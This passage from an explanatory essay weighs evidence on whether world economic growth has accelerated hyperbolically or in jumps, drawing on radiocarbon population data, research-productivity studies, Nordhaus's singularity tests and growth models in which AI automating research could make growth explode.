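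He also thinks that three exponentials fit the years after 1500 terribly. Hanson's paper supports this. When Hanson simply added the sectors together, he needed a fourth era, with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and modern industry. He admitted that this era was hard to interpret and seemed to be there only to make the transition slow enough.

Garfinkel answered that he had never expected clean exponentials. If growth wasn't hyperbolic, he thinks each era was most likely messy, with a rough ceiling on its growth rate. He also distrusts the shape of the curve after 1500. He recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas was also a one-off event that caused much of the early surge.

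His alternative is hard to refute because an irregular pattern with an upper limit doesn't predict any particular curve. Christiano complained that each unexplained revolution it allows brings it closer to the claim that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again soon.

The two men came close to agreement on the farming era. Christiano had relied on growth looking faster between 1 CE and 1700 than before. If population grew fivefold in those centuries, and had always grown at that rate, it would have risen 13,000-fold in the preceding ten thousand years, which nobody believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, which is quite plausible, and the evidence of a speed-up disappears. Christiano conceded that an error of that size was likely enough to remove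 this support for a smooth acceleration, though his overall view changed little.

Christiano and Garfinkel still disagreed about eighteenth-century China, where population more than doubled by some estimates. Christiano took this as a sign that China was accelerating too and would have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe. Garfinkel replied that farmers had planted American crops on land where rice and wheat wouldn't grow. By the estimates he preferred, income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840 and the industrial sector shrank by half. Garfinkel is more convincing, since a growing population with falling incomes suggests that land was supporting more people, not that innovation was speeding up.

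Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to size, which means a B of 1. Roodman objected that any B above zero eventually produces a singularity, so rejecting a B of 1 doesn't make steady future growth look any more likely. Garfinkel accepted this and added that, if the data were accurate, he would call them inconsistent with the hypothesis only if B were significantly below 0.5. His own interval for B reaches roughly 0.5, so by that standard the data up to 1700 don't quite rule out hyperbolic growth, and they don't rule out exponential growth either.

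Roodman's other complaint was that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had stated how far, and in what way, real data may stray from the curve. Without that, any curve can be said to fit, because any gap between it and the data can be called error. An S-curve that levels off in 1950 would pass as a fit for a population that keeps rising, even though every later error would have the same sign. Under a proper error model, such a pattern counts against the curve. Kremer did check his errors for patterns like this, and Roodman thought Garfinkel had ignored that in his example of a sudden jump to 2% growth.

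He is right about the method, though he granted that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may not beat a verbal argument. He also concedes that growth quite plausibly accelerates in episodes, and he puts significant weight on all the episodes being over. Christiano doesn't trust the singularity dates from Roodman's model, and he thinks history supports only a "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will soon take off. Garfinkel claims only that a single transition is at least as plausible as a noisy hyperbola.

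### Radiocarbon dates as a population record

Radiocarbon dating offers an alternative to the atlas for estimating ancient populations. People leave organic waste when they cook, clean and farm, and *p3k14c, a synthetic global database of archaeological radiocarbon dates* explains that archaeologists can use the number of dated samples from each period as a rough measure of population. Waste grows less than proportionally with population, so the number of dates probably understates population growth.

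Garfinkel examined several published population series by eye and saw short, steep bursts of growth, often followed by thousands of years of flat or falling numbers. He gave a one-in-three chance that such data were almost useless for this question. Christiano trusted the data less, because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind, so a new kind of settlement can look like a larger population. He had also simulated random hyperbolic growth and found that single runs looked much like these series.

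Archaeological work since then has mostly confirmed that growth came in bursts. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, studied eight regions across periods of up to 15,000 years and found repeated waves of growth lasting 365 years on average. Within almost every wave, as population grew, the growth rate first rose and then fell. This happened among both hunters and farmers. Lima and colleagues think the rate rose because larger populations innovated and cooperated more, and fell because people competed for resources. They see the Industrial Revolution as the same process with fossil fuels added.

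The result from Lima and colleagues would be the best evidence so far that population size feeds back into growth, but their method may have produced some of it. They fitted their model only to unbroken periods of growth. Any such period starts and ends near zero growth, so the rate has to rise and then fall. They also averaged the data over 200 years at a time, which can turn random ups and downs into smooth waves lasting centuries. Even if the feedback is real, it ended within a few hundred years each time and didn't produce continuing hyperbolic growth.

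Another global reconstruction points to an outside cause. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* covers 9,000 to 3,000 years ago and finds similar population growth cycles on all six inhabited continents, often in step with changes in solar activity. In Europe, growth followed climate stability much more closely than average climate conditions. Feedback inside each society can't easily explain why societies with no contact would boom at the same time.

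Radiocarbon data also count against Hanson's jump in growth from hunting to farming. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming populations in Europe grew at the same rate as foraging populations in North America at the time. According to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, most regions of Europe did have a population boom after the first farmers arrived, but their populations declined again within a few hundred years. Freeman, Robinson and colleagues, in *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations*, describe innovations that produce nearly exponential growth for thousands of years before their effect wears off.

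World totals can still show a step in the growth rate where these regional records don't. *Global population*, a 2024 analysis, finds two periods of exponential growth in compiled figures, at about 0.011% a year until around 4800 BCE and 0.067% from then until around 800 BCE. The change around 4800 BCE falls almost exactly where Hanson put the start of the farming era. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because world series for these dates tend to draw on the same few published guesses.

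Archaeologists have also begun to compare growth models in the way Roodman wanted. *Palaeodemographic modelling supports a population bottleneck during the Pleistocene-Holocene transition in Iberia* reports that Iberia's population grew by an average of about 0.02% a year between 18,000 and 8,000 years ago, but rejects a single exponential. It then ranks six models by criteria that penalise each extra parameter, and requires each phase to last at least 2,000 years so that the models can't fit noise. Nobody in the exchange between Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman compared models this way for the world as a whole.

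Radiocarbon, the best independent record, can't settle the most important dispute, however, which concerns the centuries between 1 CE and 1700, when a hyperbola and a single late transition would look most different. Archaeologists use radiocarbon less systematically to date historical sites, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, already finds the trends harder to interpret after about 800 BCE.

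### What a history of jumps would imply

If growth came in jumps, another jump is possible. Hanson estimated how fast the economy might grow in the next era by assuming that it would resemble earlier ones. In his preferred model, each change of era shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 150 to 240. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by factors of that size gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

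This range looks narrow because it comes from only three ratios. One of them compares human hunters with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, though Hanson admits the two aren't directly comparable. Without it, he is extrapolating from two events. His dates for the next jump are much less precise. Assuming that the industrial era would multiply output by as much as earlier eras had gave him 1976 or 1996, or 2072 if he used the brain era. A different assumption gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. He presented all this as conditional on faster growth being possible at all.

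The case for another acceleration doesn't depend on Hanson's figures. Garfinkel, who doubts the hyperbola, said that if the growth rate has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump ought to be above 50%. Roodman noted that Hanson could have predicted a further jump within days of the next one, which would imply something like a singularity. Showing that past growth wasn't a smooth hyperbola therefore doesn't make a future acceleration unlikely.

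But jumps are poor evidence for a loop that accelerates by itself. In Hanson's model, the farming economy doubled world output seven or eight times, a rise of nearly 200-fold, without any increase in the growth rate. If Roodman's B of 0.55 had applied, the growth rate would have risen about eighteenfold. On Hanson's account, then, faster growth required something new, not just a larger economy.

Hanson suggests that size may still help bring about a faster way of growing, either because one is impossible below a certain scale or because a larger economy gets more chances to discover one. In that case the techno-capital loop would be real, but it would make the economy bigger without making it grow faster until the economy reached the threshold. Nobody can tell from the growth rate beforehand where the threshold is, or whether there is another one.

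In Hanson's model, a new era should begin as a small activity that already grows at the new pace, so such activities are the place to look for one. He proposed that the industrial era began this way, with science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He also noted that computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades. But he says that almost every activity that grows faster than the economy eventually slows to the economy's pace, and that such an activity very rarely raises the whole economy to its own pace.

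## Economic growth and research effort since 1870

Nobody can measure world output in the year 1000, but records since the late nineteenth century are good enough to compare growth rates from one generation to the next. Science, industrial research and investment have all expanded enormously since then, so a techno-capital loop strong enough to accelerate growth should be visible in the records.

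### Steady growth in income per person

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), Charles Jones imagined a forecaster in 1929 who fits an exponential to American income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast for 1987 would have been about 5% too high, even though the forecaster knew nothing of the Depression, the Second World War, antibiotics or computers. Income per person grew by 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75% a year from 1929 to 1987.

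These figures give a rough estimate of the feedback exponent B. American income per person roughly tripled between the midpoints of 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, while its growth rate rose from 1.81% to 1.91%. If the higher income caused all of the rise in the growth rate, B is about 0.05 and the singularity is about a thousand years away. If B were 0.55, the value Roodman fitted to world output, the growth rate would have reached about 3.4%.

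The estimate is less precise than it looks because growth varies so much from year to year. Jones's 95% confidence interval for the change in the average rate ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. The rise of about 1.6 points implied by a B of 0.55 falls just inside that range. But if growth had almost doubled, a forecast from 1929 would have been far too low, whereas it was slightly too high.

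Growth in other rich countries was less steady. In all fourteen that Jones examined, growth was faster in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929, by 1.6 percentage points a year in the United Kingdom and 4 points in Japan. But growth slowed between 1950 and 1988 in eleven of them, and the slowdown was statistically significant in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Jones thinks most of this pattern was due to postwar recovery. The war had destroyed factories and equipment, so new investment brought unusually large gains until these countries had rebuilt. This speedup and slowdown isn't the continuous acceleration that hyperbolic growth requires.

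Income per person can rise because workers have more machines or because they use the same machines better. To separate the two, economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, which is their usual measure of technology. According to The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, they can't measure TFP directly. They subtract the part of output growth that extra labour and capital explain and count the rest as TFP growth, so it includes any errors in the other figures.

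American TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970, according to the decade averages since 1890 in Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). It averaged 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014. Computing kept getting much cheaper throughout, and the slowdown came in the decades when businesses were buying computers in large numbers.

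### More researchers without faster growth

Jones was mainly testing theories that economists had recently developed, in which people create technology by doing research and the economy's growth rate depends on how much research they do. In the versions by Paul Romer and several others, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate.

Since the early 1950s, the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States has grown more than fivefold. If growth had risen in proportion, as Romer's model predicts, an economy growing at 1.9% a year would now be growing at more than 9%, but American growth did not rise. A companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), changes Romer's model to remove this prediction. In the new version, the long-run growth rate depends on factors such as population growth, and a one-time doubling of research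 effort makes a country richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

Jones also tested the capital half of the loop. The simpler AK models make output proportional to a broad stock of capital that includes skills as well as machines, so a country that permanently invests a larger share of its income grows permanently faster. Many rich countries raised that share after 1950, but Jones estimated that a lasting increase in investment raises growth for only eight to ten years. After that, the country is richer but grows at its old rate.

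Supporters of these theories could reply that something else held growth down by just enough to hide the effect. Jones thought this would take an "astonishing coincidence", because schooling, trade and research all changed in ways that should have raised growth. No coincidence is needed if each discovery makes the next one harder. Firms and governments then have to employ more researchers to get the same growth, and the extra effort roughly offsets the extra difficulty.

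The steady growth rate may also have depended on changes that can't continue indefinitely. Jones (2002) notes that fewer than a quarter of American adults had completed high school in 1940, and more than 80% had by 1993. The share with at least four years of college rose from about 5% to more than 20%. Over the same period, a growing fraction of workers in rich countries went into research. None of these shares can pass 100%. On this reading, Americans kept growth at about 2% by educating far more people and employing far more of them in research, and they will need another source of growth once those shares stop rising.

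### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

To find out whether discoveries really are getting harder, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separated growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. A simple count of researchers leaves out what companies spend on laboratories, equipment and assistants, so Bloom and colleagues divided total research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. This gives the number of such workers the money could have hired.

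The best-known result in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Suppose 100 researchers were enough in 1971. A doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35% a year, so each researcher contributed 0.35 percentage points. With 1,800 researchers and the same growth rate, each contributes about 0.02 points. Research productivity has fallen by 94%, and the industry has had to double its research effort every ten or eleven years to keep density growing at the same rate.

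The whole American economy shows the same pattern. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while TFP growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every thirteen years. If the number of researchers had stopped growing and research productivity had kept falling at that pace, growth would have halved every thirteen years too.

National totals are consistent with a different explanation. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of products, and researchers spread out across them. The number working on each product might then stay constant, and each researcher might be as productive as ever. This was the main defence of theories in which growth depends on research, and it is why Bloom and colleagues studied single products, where new varieties can't spread researchers more thinly.

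Yields per acre of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew at fairly steady rates from the 1960s, while research effort to improve these crops rose between about threefold and more than twentyfold, depending on the crop and on what counted as research. In medicine, research effort on new drugs was about nine times as large by the 2010s as in 1970, but research productivity, measured by the number of new kinds of drug approved per unit of effort, fell by a factor of about five. Published trials of cancer treatments each saved fewer years of life on average by 2006 than in the mid-1980s. Among listed companies, research productivity measured from the growth of sales, employment or market value fell by roughly 10% a year, about twice as fast as in the economy as a whole.

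### Objections to the measure

Some of these figures depend on debatable choices. A chip company's research budget also pays for better circuit designs and software, so dividing the growth of density by the whole budget understates what researchers achieved. Crop scientists work on taste and pest resistance as well as yields. Counting new drugs treats a cure and a slight variation on an older medicine as equal. An industry also benefits from research outside its own budget. These problems matter a good deal for any single figure, but to produce the whole decline they would have to grow steadily worse, by a factor of 18 in the case of chips, and it is hard to see why that would happen in chips, farming and medicine at once.

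The choice of unit is a deeper problem. According to Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, there is no obvious reason to use a constant percentage growth rate as the benchmark. Doubling the transistor count of a Pentium 4 adds about 18,000 times as many transistors as doubling that of Intel's first processor. It takes 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity, measured as transistors added per researcher, has risen about a thousandfold.

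The percentage is still the right unit for testing whether growth accelerates. But the falling ratio doesn't mean that research has become a worse investment, because a 1% improvement is worth far more in a large economy than in a small one. That is one reason companies keep paying for research.

The same figures are some of the best evidence that the techno-capital loop exists. American research effort grew by more than 4% a year for seven decades, faster than the economy, and companies and governments paid for it as they grew richer. So the loop was operating, with a great deal of money, but the growth rate didn't rise.

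### Philippon's case for constant amounts

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, thinks exponential growth is the wrong baseline. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he argues that TFP grows by a roughly constant amount each year. In his words, new ideas "add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it". If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1 each year, it grows by 1% at first but by only 0.5% when it reaches 200.

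Philippon found that American TFP has grown in nearly a straight line for about 90 years, and that a straight line fits better than an exponential in every country with TFP data. He fitted an exponential to 1947–1983 and extended it to 2019, in a chart reproduced in the newspaper column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*. The exponential ran far above actual productivity, whereas a straight line fitted well throughout. He therefore needs no special explanation for the slowdown in growth after 1970, because a constant gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

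When TFP grows by a constant amount each year, income per person grows by increasing amounts, because better technology makes it profitable to install more machines, which raise output further. In a standard model where capital earns about a third of national income, income per person is proportional to TFP raised to the power 1.5. When TFP doubles from 100 to 200 in the example, the yearly gain in income becomes about 40% larger, but income's growth rate falls from 1.5% to 0.75%.

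In Philippon's model, the growth rate of TFP is a constant divided by TFP, so the feedback exponent B in the growth equation is −1. For income per person, B is about −0.67. Philippon therefore expects living standards to rise by ever larger amounts while growth rates fall towards zero. His results contradict steady exponential growth, and they contradict hyperbolic growth much more strongly.

But the straight line holds only within periods. Philippon divides history since 1650 into three, with breaks around 1830 and 1930, and the yearly gain is larger after each break. The growth rate can therefore rise over several centuries even though it falls within every period. Like Hanson's eras, his model describes growth between jumps but doesn't explain what causes them or predict whether another is coming. A series of straight lines can also fit almost any rising curve if it has enough breaks,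 though two in more than 350 years isn't many.

If the yearly gain has been constant since 1930, the growth rate should have been falling since then, but in Nordhaus's decade averages it keeps rising until the 1950s. The Depression and the war distorted those decades, so the averages cast doubt on a constant gain but don't refute it.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, not Charles, with López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) provides a stronger statistical test of the additive and exponential models. It uses Bayesian methods, which update a stated starting belief with data. The additive model was given a low starting probability, and the American data still favoured it. The paper describes American TFP as "conditionally additive", which means that the best guess for next year's gain doesn't depend on how high TFP already is. A February 2026 draft made the claim "across countries and time periods".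 The later version makes the strong claim for the United States, and says that TFP series from other countries also fit the additive model and not the exponential one.

Callum Jones and his co-authors add that professional forecasts also match the additive model. This is weaker support because it concerns expectations, which forecasters may have lowered simply because growth had disappointed them.

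Under Philippon's view, the fall in research productivity would be smaller but would not disappear. If absolute TFP gains have been constant since 1930 while research effort has risen 23-fold, each researcher adds about 1/23 as much as before. Measured by percentage growth in TFP, research productivity fell 41-fold.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

This evidence covers only the past, and growth might still be about to speed up. William Nordhaus, whose computing data show a break around 1945, asked what signs of a coming speedup would appear in ordinary economic statistics. He circulated the work from 2015 and published it as Nordhaus (2021). He defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year, far short of the infinite growth in Roodman's equation.

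His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, computers and software can easily take over work from people, and businesses use more and more of them as they get cheaper. Growth then keeps speeding up, because machines can produce more machines. If the elasticity is below 1, every product still needs people, energy and materials, and those scarce inputs limit growth however cheap computing becomes.

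Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all of the income, but total income grows so fast that wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80.

He then listed what an economy on this path should look like and checked American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

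| What Nordhaus looked for | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Much slower since 1970 | Negative |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but singularity around 2100 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Slowly falling since 1960 | Negative |
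| Computers, software and similar assets forming more of all capital | Rising, though not recently for computing equipment | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

The last test addresses a complaint by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If other industries were getting much better technology than the statistics record, they should be producing more with the same measured inputs, so their productivity should be rising quickly. Nordhaus found that it was not rising quickly.

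He also tested the demand side, using 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. If people spent a growing share of their income on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, the fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy and raise its growth rate. People tended to spend a slightly smaller share on those goods, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1% a year. Telephone, Internet and video services were an exception, since their prices fell and their share of spending rose, but the pattern among them wasn't consistent.

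Two of the six tests in the table came out positive, and both put the singularity about a century away. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists slightly different tests from the published work, including faster wage growth and rapidly falling prices of capital goods. Those two tests also failed, so the only positive ones were again capital's share of income and the growing weight of information technology.

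How much the failed tests prove depends on when the signs would appear. In the simulation, growth rises slowly at first and takes about seven decades to explode, so a country could be on this path for a long time without a clear rise in productivity growth. The income test should give an early signal, and it was positive. Nordhaus estimated when capital's share of income would reach 80% by extending its recent increase in a straight line, which he called a primitive exercise. In his own model, capital accumulates at an increasing rate, so its share would probably reach 80% sooner. But part of the recent increase may come from housing or data errors, which have nothing to do with computers replacing workers.

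The first test matters most because everything else in the model follows from the elasticity. On that test, Nordhaus concluded that "the data speak softly if at all". In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that the data had rejected four of the six predictions and that other growth models are possible. The tests are evidence against only one route to explosive growth.

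Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about whether these tests should outweigh Roodman's projection of a singularity around 2047. One thought Nordhaus's method was no more trustworthy than Roodman's, because it relies on a few decades of data and strong assumptions about how technology works. But he also thought that periods of slow growth tend to persist, which Roodman's equation ignores, and that accounting for this would delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years. The size of that delay is a guess, but a later date is consistent with the record since 2000, over which Roodman's own date kept moving back.

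### American growth from 2002 to 2025

Kurzweil made a GDP forecast that can be checked against official figures. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI, 2026), returns to the January 2001 version of his essay on accelerating returns. He wrote there that the American economy could safely grow faster than the 3.5% a year that policymakers then treated as the limit. He expected recessions to be shallow and short, and the long-term growth rate to continue "at a double exponential rate".

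Between 2002 and 2024, annual growth passed 3.5% only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The recession that began at the end of 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s. According to FAI, Kurzweil omitted the paragraph with the 3.5% figure from later reprints of the essay.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil accepted that measured productivity growth had slowed since the Internet boom of the 1990s, and called the slowdown one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade. His main explanation was that GDP leaves out most of the value of free services. A smartphone does far more than the $3.1 million computer he used as a student in the 1960s, but it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. He also estimated that social media benefits Americans by more than $1 trillion a year, valuing the time they spend on it at what they could have earned instead.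 The official figures include about $36 billion of advertising revenue.

Even if that estimate is right, the forecast was still wrong. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2019, so another trillion would add roughly 5%. Over the fifteen years in which social media spread, that is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would leave growth well below 3.5%. The true figure is probably smaller, because people used to spend much of that time watching television, which was also free and also undercounted in GDP.

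FAI adds that if the gains from information technology go mainly to consumers as free or cheap services, they don't produce the taxable income that would pay off public debt. They also don't produce the profits that pay for more technology, so this defence of accelerating returns weakens the link between technology and capital that the techno-capital loop depends on.

US growth picked up in 2025. It was above an annual rate of 3.5% in most quarters after Donald Trump returned to office in January, though official figures ran only to the third quarter when FAI published its analysis in January 2026. To test whether such growth indicated a change, FAI fitted a standard textbook forecasting model to quarterly growth since the end of 2020 and calculated the range that should contain 99% of future quarters up to the end of 2027 if nothing had changed. Growth of 5% fell inside the range, and growth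 of 10% fell well outside it.

The range is wide partly because the model was fitted to the recovery from the pandemic, when growth was unusually high and erratic. A narrower range might let an analyst detect an acceleration earlier. But a few strong quarters would still be weak evidence of one. The American economy has had 5% quarters before without a lasting acceleration, and tax cuts, a change in trade or a boom in building data centres can produce strong quarters as easily as better technology can.

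That makes it difficult to credit AI with any particular part of recent growth. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AI to follow earlier technologies, which kept the economy on its 2% path instead of raising it above that path. On that view, new technologies produce the trend, so AI could be extremely important without ever causing a visible jump in GDP. AI's effect could also be delayed, as it was with the computers of the 1970s and 1980s, which had little visible effect on American growth until the 1990s at the earliest.

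Some growth forecasts are high enough to test soon. Elon Musk forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. The first forecast can be checked by mid-2027. FAI would count even one quarter at 10% as compelling evidence that the old trend had broken, unless the country was recovering from a war, an epidemic or a financial crisis. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon predicted growth of more than 5% in 2027. By FAI's calculation, growth that high would not necessarily show that the trend had changed.

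## What growth theory says about when feedback accelerates

Rich countries have had a working techno-capital loop since at least 1870, yet their growth rate has stayed roughly constant. Growth theory can explain this, and it also implies that growth would accelerate if machines could replace people in nearly all work.

### Why growth settles down in Solow's model

In the 1950s the economist Robert Solow modelled an economy that saves part of its output and spends it on machines. More machines produce more output, which pays for more machines, so the model contains the capital half of the loop. But if the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less than the one before. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives the example of handing out laptops around the world, which raises productivity until nobody is left to use another one. If capital earns a third of national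 income, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%. Machines also wear out, so eventually all the savings go on replacing old ones.

In Solow's model, income per person therefore stops growing unless technology improves. He assumed that technology improves at a constant rate that nothing in the economy affects. If that rate is 1% a year, income per person ends up growing by 1.5% a year. A country that saves more gets richer but doesn't keep growing faster, as Jones found for the rich countries after 1950.

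As Roodman points out, Solow in effect built constant growth into his model. In the model, a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves, although richer societies spend more on research. Because the model leaves out the link from profit to technology, it can't test whether that link is strong. Davidson found that most projections of the world economy to 2100 use models of this kind. Their forecasts of 1% to 2% annual growth in income per person largely follow from their assumption about technology.

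### When research makes technology

Paul Romer and Charles Jones made technology a product of research. One equation covers both of their models:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. β, which is different from the feedback exponent B, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Romer's model β is 0, so past discoveries don't make the next one harder. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that a given number of researchers can produce.

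Suppose first that the number of researchers never changes. Starting from a growth rate of g₀, the equation gives

growth rate after t years = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

If β is 0, growth stays constant. If β is 3, roughly what Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy imply, growth that starts at 1% a year falls to 0.25% after a century. Technology improves about 1.6-fold over that time, compared with 2.7-fold at a steady 1%.

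Now suppose that the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. The extra researchers raise the growth rate by a proportion λn each year, while harder ideas reduce it by a proportion β times the growth rate. These forces balance when

growth rate = λn / β

Growth moves toward this level from above or below. With λ at 1, β at 3 and the number of researchers growing by 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.3% a year. If growth in the number of researchers slows to 1% a year, technology eventually improves by only 0.3% a year. The formula expresses Jones's explanation of steady growth. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that models of this type explain the recent record. He also thinks stagnation is a serious possibility, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow.

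Acceleration becomes possible when technology itself supplies the researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest case, in which AI does all AI research, and better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, and putting that into the idea equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

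This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B equal to λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r is the returns to research, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that when r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles the supply of AI researchers, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort.

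The table gives one example on each side of the threshold. In both, λ is 1 and the first doubling of technology takes a year.

| Doubling | r = 2 (β = 0.5) | r = 0.5 (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 48 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| All later doublings | Finished within 41 months of the start | Each takes twice as long as the last |

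When r is 0.5, each doubling of technology still increases the number of researchers. After the fourth doubling there are 16 times as many, but the difficulty of the work has grown even faster, so the fifth doubling takes 16 years.

Whether growth accelerates depends only on r, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ and β separately. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but the infinite series of doublings takes more than six years instead of under three and a half. This is why limits on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel could delay a singularity without preventing it.

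An r of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, but this is a knife-edge condition, and Davidson reports that a wide class of growth models depends on such a condition. In 2020, Pietro Peretto proposed a model that avoids this. Research in his model has increasing returns, but new firms keep appearing and spread the research more thinly, which holds growth steady. Davidson doubts the model because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than population, and that banning new firms would make output infinite. He still takes it as a reason to think that market pressures might hold growth steady in some other way.

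### What happens when people reinvest in every input

The discussion so far has considered only how research builds on technology, but a richer economy can also pay for more machines, skills and sometimes people. Roodman illustrates why this matters with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output.

Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the workers, machines and skills would double output on its own, since people could copy every factory and its staff. But technology has doubled too, and all the factories can use the same ideas at once, so each produces twice as much and total output goes from 1 to 4.

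In the next generation, four times the output allows four times the reinvestment, so each input grows by four units, from 2 to 6. With three times the workers, machines and skills, and technology that is three times as good, output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. After another generation it reaches 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1 throughout, output would have gone from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

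Roodman's example makes technology as easy to build up as machines, which corresponds to an r of 1. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a less generous figure of about 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy. They show that growth can accelerate even so. Let κ be the number of times output doubles when everything except technology that people can buy more of doubles once. If a doubling of output goes into both research and these other inputs, technology doubles r times and the other inputs add κ doublings. Growth accelerates if

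r + κ > 1

With r at 0.32, κ has to be above 0.68. If extra output can buy more of everything, including workers, κ is about 1 and the condition holds easily. If the number of workers is fixed and capital earns a third of income, κ is about 0.33 and r + κ is only 0.65.

The next table applies these values to Roodman's example.

| Assumptions | Output at the start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
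|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's example (r = 1, κ = 1) | 1 | 4 | 36 | 1,764 |
| Harder ideas, workers increase with output (r = 0.32, κ = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 26 |
| Harder ideas, fixed number of workers (r = 0.32, κ = 0.33) | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Growth per generation rises from about 150% to 190% and then 256% in the middle row, but falls from 57% to 46% and then 38% in the bottom row. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from whether extra output can be used to add workers.

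### How falling fertility broke the old loop

For most of history, extra output produced extra workers, as in Kremer's model. Davidson argues that this link broke in the richest countries around 1880, during the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. From then on, extra output produced richer and better educated people, but not more of them. This broke the loop from ideas to output to people and back to ideas, so growth stopped accelerating.

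This would also explain why Roodman's equation fits the long record tolerably but overestimates recent growth. Extra output produced extra people for most of that record, and the equation assumes that output can still expand every input.

Davidson also considers whether ideas became harder to find in the twentieth century. He concludes from several models that growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, and that the fall in fertility would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had stayed much easier to find. He remains uncertain, partly because economists dispute whether growth was accelerating smoothly before the Industrial Revolution.

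Growth theory may also support the old loop less than he suggests. Farmers could add people and tools but not land. If a third of income went to land, κ was about 0.67. Adding the modern estimate of r, 0.32, gives 0.99, which is almost exactly the threshold and implies hardly any acceleration. Nobody has measured r for farming societies, and it may have been higher.

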